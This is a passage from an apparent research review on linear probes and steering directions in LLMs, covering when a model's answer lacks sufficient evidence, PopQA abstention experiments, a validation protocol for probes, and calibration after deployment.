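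In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, the best probes for truthfulness and for sentiment had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for Δμ. The best directions for steering were always closer to Δμ. The best probe for truthfulness changed the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as Δμ did, while the best probe for sentiment steered about as well as Δμ.

If steering with a probe's direction fails, that is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the information. A direction that steers well also may not be the best detector. Lavi and colleagues chose their direction for its effect on abstention, and it was a worse detector than a trained classifier within each dataset.

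The experiment closest to this report's subject used 4,000 questions from PopQA, which asks for facts about people, places and works. The models received no passages, so the experiment tested recall and not the use of supplied evidence. Each model gave one ordinary answer and five sampled ones. An error counted as uncertain if none of the six answers was right and at most two samples repeated the original wrong answer, and as confident if at least four samples repeated it. Pushing along Δμ towards "unknown" changed the abstention rate by the following amounts, in percentage points.

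| Original answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |

The push had about as little effect on confident errors as on correct answers, so it can't be relied on to stop a model that always gives the same wrong answer. Stronger random pushes also turned many more uncertain errors than confident ones into abstentions. Uncertain answers seem to change under almost any disturbance, and the main advantage of Δμ over a random push is that it produces more abstentions for the same side effect.

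The "unknown" direction also partly reflects the decision to abstain. The model had declined to answer 68–92% of the questions it never answered correctly, so the direction largely separates declined questions from correctly answered ones. For this property, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ in Qwen and Gemma, but less well in Llama.

If missing passages have a similar effect, steering would do little for questions like van Buuren's biased ones, where the model consistently gives the same wrong answer without the passage. Nobody appears to have tested this. A researcher could repeat the experiment on questions that the model answers correctly with the passage, then remove the passage and divide the resulting errors in the same way.

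Detection also transferred between models better than steering did. A linear map, fitted on neutral text, translated the "unknown" directions from one model's hidden states to another's. The transferred probes kept 89–96% of the receiving model's above-chance AUROC, but the transferred steering directions had only 30–79% of the effect of the model's own. Part of that loss may come from imperfections in the map, but a probe that works in several models still doesn't guarantee that the same intervention will work in them.

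### A validation protocol

No published study has run all the checks that a sufficiency probe needs. The table lists eight checks and the main studies that have run them, whether or not the probe did well.

| Check | What it rules out | Done by | Partly done by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, changed evidence | The question's topic, wording and difficulty | Uyar; Huq and colleagues | Xie and colleagues (evidence grows with length) |
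| Closed-book screening | Recall of the answer | – | Uyar; Huq and colleagues; Lavi and colleagues (one dataset) |
| Text-only baselines | Word overlap, length and telltale words | Uyar | Huq and colleagues |
| Partial inputs | A cue in the question or the evidence alone | He and Chen | Uyar (question only) |
| Label audit | Errors in the dataset | He and Chen | Lavi and colleagues; Huq and colleagues |
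| Unseen kinds of gap | Traces of how one dataset was made | Lavi and colleagues; Heindrich and colleagues | Slobodkin and colleagues; Huq and colleagues |
| Intervention with random directions | Information the model holds but doesn't use, and effects of any disturbance | Du and Hu | Slobodkin and colleagues; Lavi and colleagues; Huq and colleagues |
| Calibration after deployment | Scores that no longer mean what they did in testing | – | Li and colleagues (a new dataset, not live use) |

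No study fully carries out closed-book screening. Uyar discarded the questions that the model could answer from memory, and Huq and colleagues avoided them by using invented names, but those questions are needed to distinguish missing evidence from missing knowledge. A complete test would report the AUROC separately for questions the model can answer from memory and questions it can't. If the signal is about the evidence, the two figures should be close, and the same threshold should work for both. Many of Sun and colleagues' trivia questions are suitable for this test, and Itai and colleagues' matched pairs are a good template for writing more.

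A label audit should include cases the probe got right as well as its errors, which were all that Lavi and colleagues checked. Huq and colleagues checked a tenth of their data, but for correct name replacement and coherent documents, which isn't the same as judging whether the documents answer the question. An audit also sets a limit on what an honest probe can score. If a random fraction e of the labels in each class is wrong, a detector that perfectly separates the true cases has an expected AUROC of

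(1 − e)² + e(1 − e) = 1 − e.

The first term covers pairs in which both labels are right. The second covers pairs in which one label is wrong, and the detector can order these only by chance. At the 10% error rate found in the hand check of MuSiQue, the limit is 0.90. A probe that scores 0.97 on such data has probably learned something about how the dataset's makers produced the labels.

Interventions should be judged by an outcome that doesn't depend on the probe. Huq and colleagues replaced the hidden state of one example with that of another and found that their classifier's prediction usually followed the replacement. This is unsurprising because the new state contains everything the model had computed about the other example at that point. They also found that the replacement had some influence on the generated text but didn't fully explain it. A better test would first remove the general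 tendency to decline from the insufficiency direction. It would then compare the effect of adding this direction with that of adding random directions that have the same side effect, with people or another model classifying the replies. If the model still claims that the answer is missing from sufficient passages, the part of the direction specific to evidence probably affects its replies.

Calibration is the only check that a developer has to repeat. Suppose the developer tested a probe on data where half the cases were insufficient, and a score of u meant that a fraction u of such cases really were. If only a share π of live queries lacks evidence, the corrected probability u′ satisfies

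u′ / (1 − u′) = [u / (1 − u)] × [π / (1 − π)].

With π = 5%, a score of 0.85 corresponds to a probability of only 0.23. But the correction assumes that only the frequency of insufficient evidence has changed. That assumption is unsafe, because Lavi and colleagues had to reset their threshold for each new dataset, so the developer needs labels from live queries. Some developers may estimate the chance of a correct answer, as Li and colleagues do. Li and colleagues define that chance for a fixed way of answering, so a new model or prompt can change it even if the queries stay the same.

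Checking flagged queries is fairly easy. If about 23% of flags are correct, a random sample of 400 is enough to estimate that share to within about four percentage points. Missed cases are much harder to count, because a developer has to look for them among the unflagged queries, where they are rare. If the probe catches 85% of insufficient cases and wrongly flags 15% of the others, fewer than 1% of the unflagged queries lack sufficient evidence, and checking 400 of them would turn up about four.
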